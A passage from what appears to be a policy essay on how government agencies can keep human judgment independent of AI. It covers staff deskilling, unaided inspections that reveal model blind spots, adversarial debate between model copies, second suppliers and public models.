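Most of the loss was among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent. People chose how to use the chatbot, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the groups. Participants were also online volunteers whose pay did not depend on being right, while an inspector with a license to protect has more reason to persist.

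Other experiments suggest that the way people use AI affects how much skill they keep or gain. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's later unaided skill at logic puzzles depended more on how much they had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they had asked for help. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who got feedback on how they were using an AI assistant later performed about as well unaided as people who had never had one. He, Li and colleagues (2025) found in a field experiment with 336 medical students that using AI in training improved their diagnoses of lung cancer. An agency therefore doesn't need to ban AI to preserve skill, but it has to give staff time to think through cases that the AI could finish faster.

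A government could test whether its staff are losing skill by using AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the loss as the difference between how well people decide once AI is taken away and how well they would have decided had they never used it. Comparing one office before and after it adopts AI cannot measure this cleanly, because other things change too. A state could measure it better by introducing AI in randomly chosen offices first, then testing the staff of all offices without AI.

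Unaided work can also reveal the AI's blind spots. Suppose a department has inspectors judge a random tenth of its nursing homes without AI. Of the 20 dangerous homes in 1,000 that the AI misses, about two will fall in the sample, and inspectors who catch 90 percent of dangerous homes will probably find both. If those homes are also hard for people to judge, the inspectors may find only one. Even one missed home gives the department an error to investigate, and every other department that uses the same model can learn from it. Since departments can learn from inspections they didn't pay for, each has a reason to wait for another to do them.

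### Opposed tasks

In court, opposing lawyers look for weaknesses in each other's cases. A licensing department could similarly instruct one AI to argue for closing a nursing home and another to argue for keeping it open, then leave the decision to an official. This adds little expense, since both AIs can be copies of one model. The two arguments may include points that the model would have omitted from a single balanced answer, and they make it harder for the official to accept the first recommendation without thinking.

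But two copies of a model told to argue opposite sides still miss the same things. If the home has forged its staff's training certificates and the model cannot recognize the forgery, neither copy will mention it. The official will hear a vigorous debate that leaves out the most important fact, and may trust the result more because it was challenged. Another copy acting as judge would miss the forgery too.

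Opposing lawyers also gather their own evidence, and agencies could do the same. One AI could work from inspection reports and the other from hospital admissions and families' complaints. A forged certificate would not mislead the second AI, which would never see it. Salako and Strigini warn that making two versions differently is not enough reason to expect that they will rarely fail together, so the department would still have to test the arrangement. It could plant known problems in old files and count how many neither side raises. The main expense would be collecting the additional evidence.

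### Second suppliers and public models

Federal procurement law already lets an agency exclude a supplier from a competition to keep an alternative one. The permitted reasons include reducing costs through competition and ensuring a continuous supply, but not obtaining products that make different mistakes. An agency that keeps two AI developers under contract is therefore safer if one fails to deliver, but it does not necessarily get independent judgments from their systems. Paying for a second supplier is also hard to defend while the first one works, as the House's vote against the F-35's alternative engine showed.

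*The Digital Gorilla* proposes broader limits on concentration. It would keep private, public and open-source models in competition, which it compares to the New Deal's use of antitrust law to restrain private companies that controlled essential services. Communities could refuse an AI system after an assessment of its effects, and an AI's authority to make decisions would expire unless officials renewed it. Expiry would at least give a city a regular occasion to consider another supplier. The paper acknowledges that too much dispersal can start a race to the bottom, and that committees may multiply while decisions stall. It does not estimate the cost of its proposals.

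The paper also compares public AI to a public utility. A publicly owned model would free agencies from a company's terms, but it could create a new single center of control. A president who can order every department to stop using Claude could also order changes to a federal model. A model run jointly by several states would be harder for one official to control. A public model trained on the same web pages as commercial models would probably share many of their errors. It would add more independence if its builders used sources that commercial developers lack, such as agencies' records of how past decisions turned out.

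Independent judgment also needs funding, because a county that keeps it pays the whole cost while its neighbors share the benefit. The Ostroms' theory suggests giving this task to a government whose territory includes everyone who benefits, which here would usually be the state. The state could pay for tiebreakers and inspections done without AI, and require counties to publish the cases where people and AI disagreed. But if it also chose each county's AI model to guarantee variety, a mistake in its choices would affect every county. The state can avoid this by paying for independent judgments and letting counties choose their own tools, though some would probably still choose the same ones.
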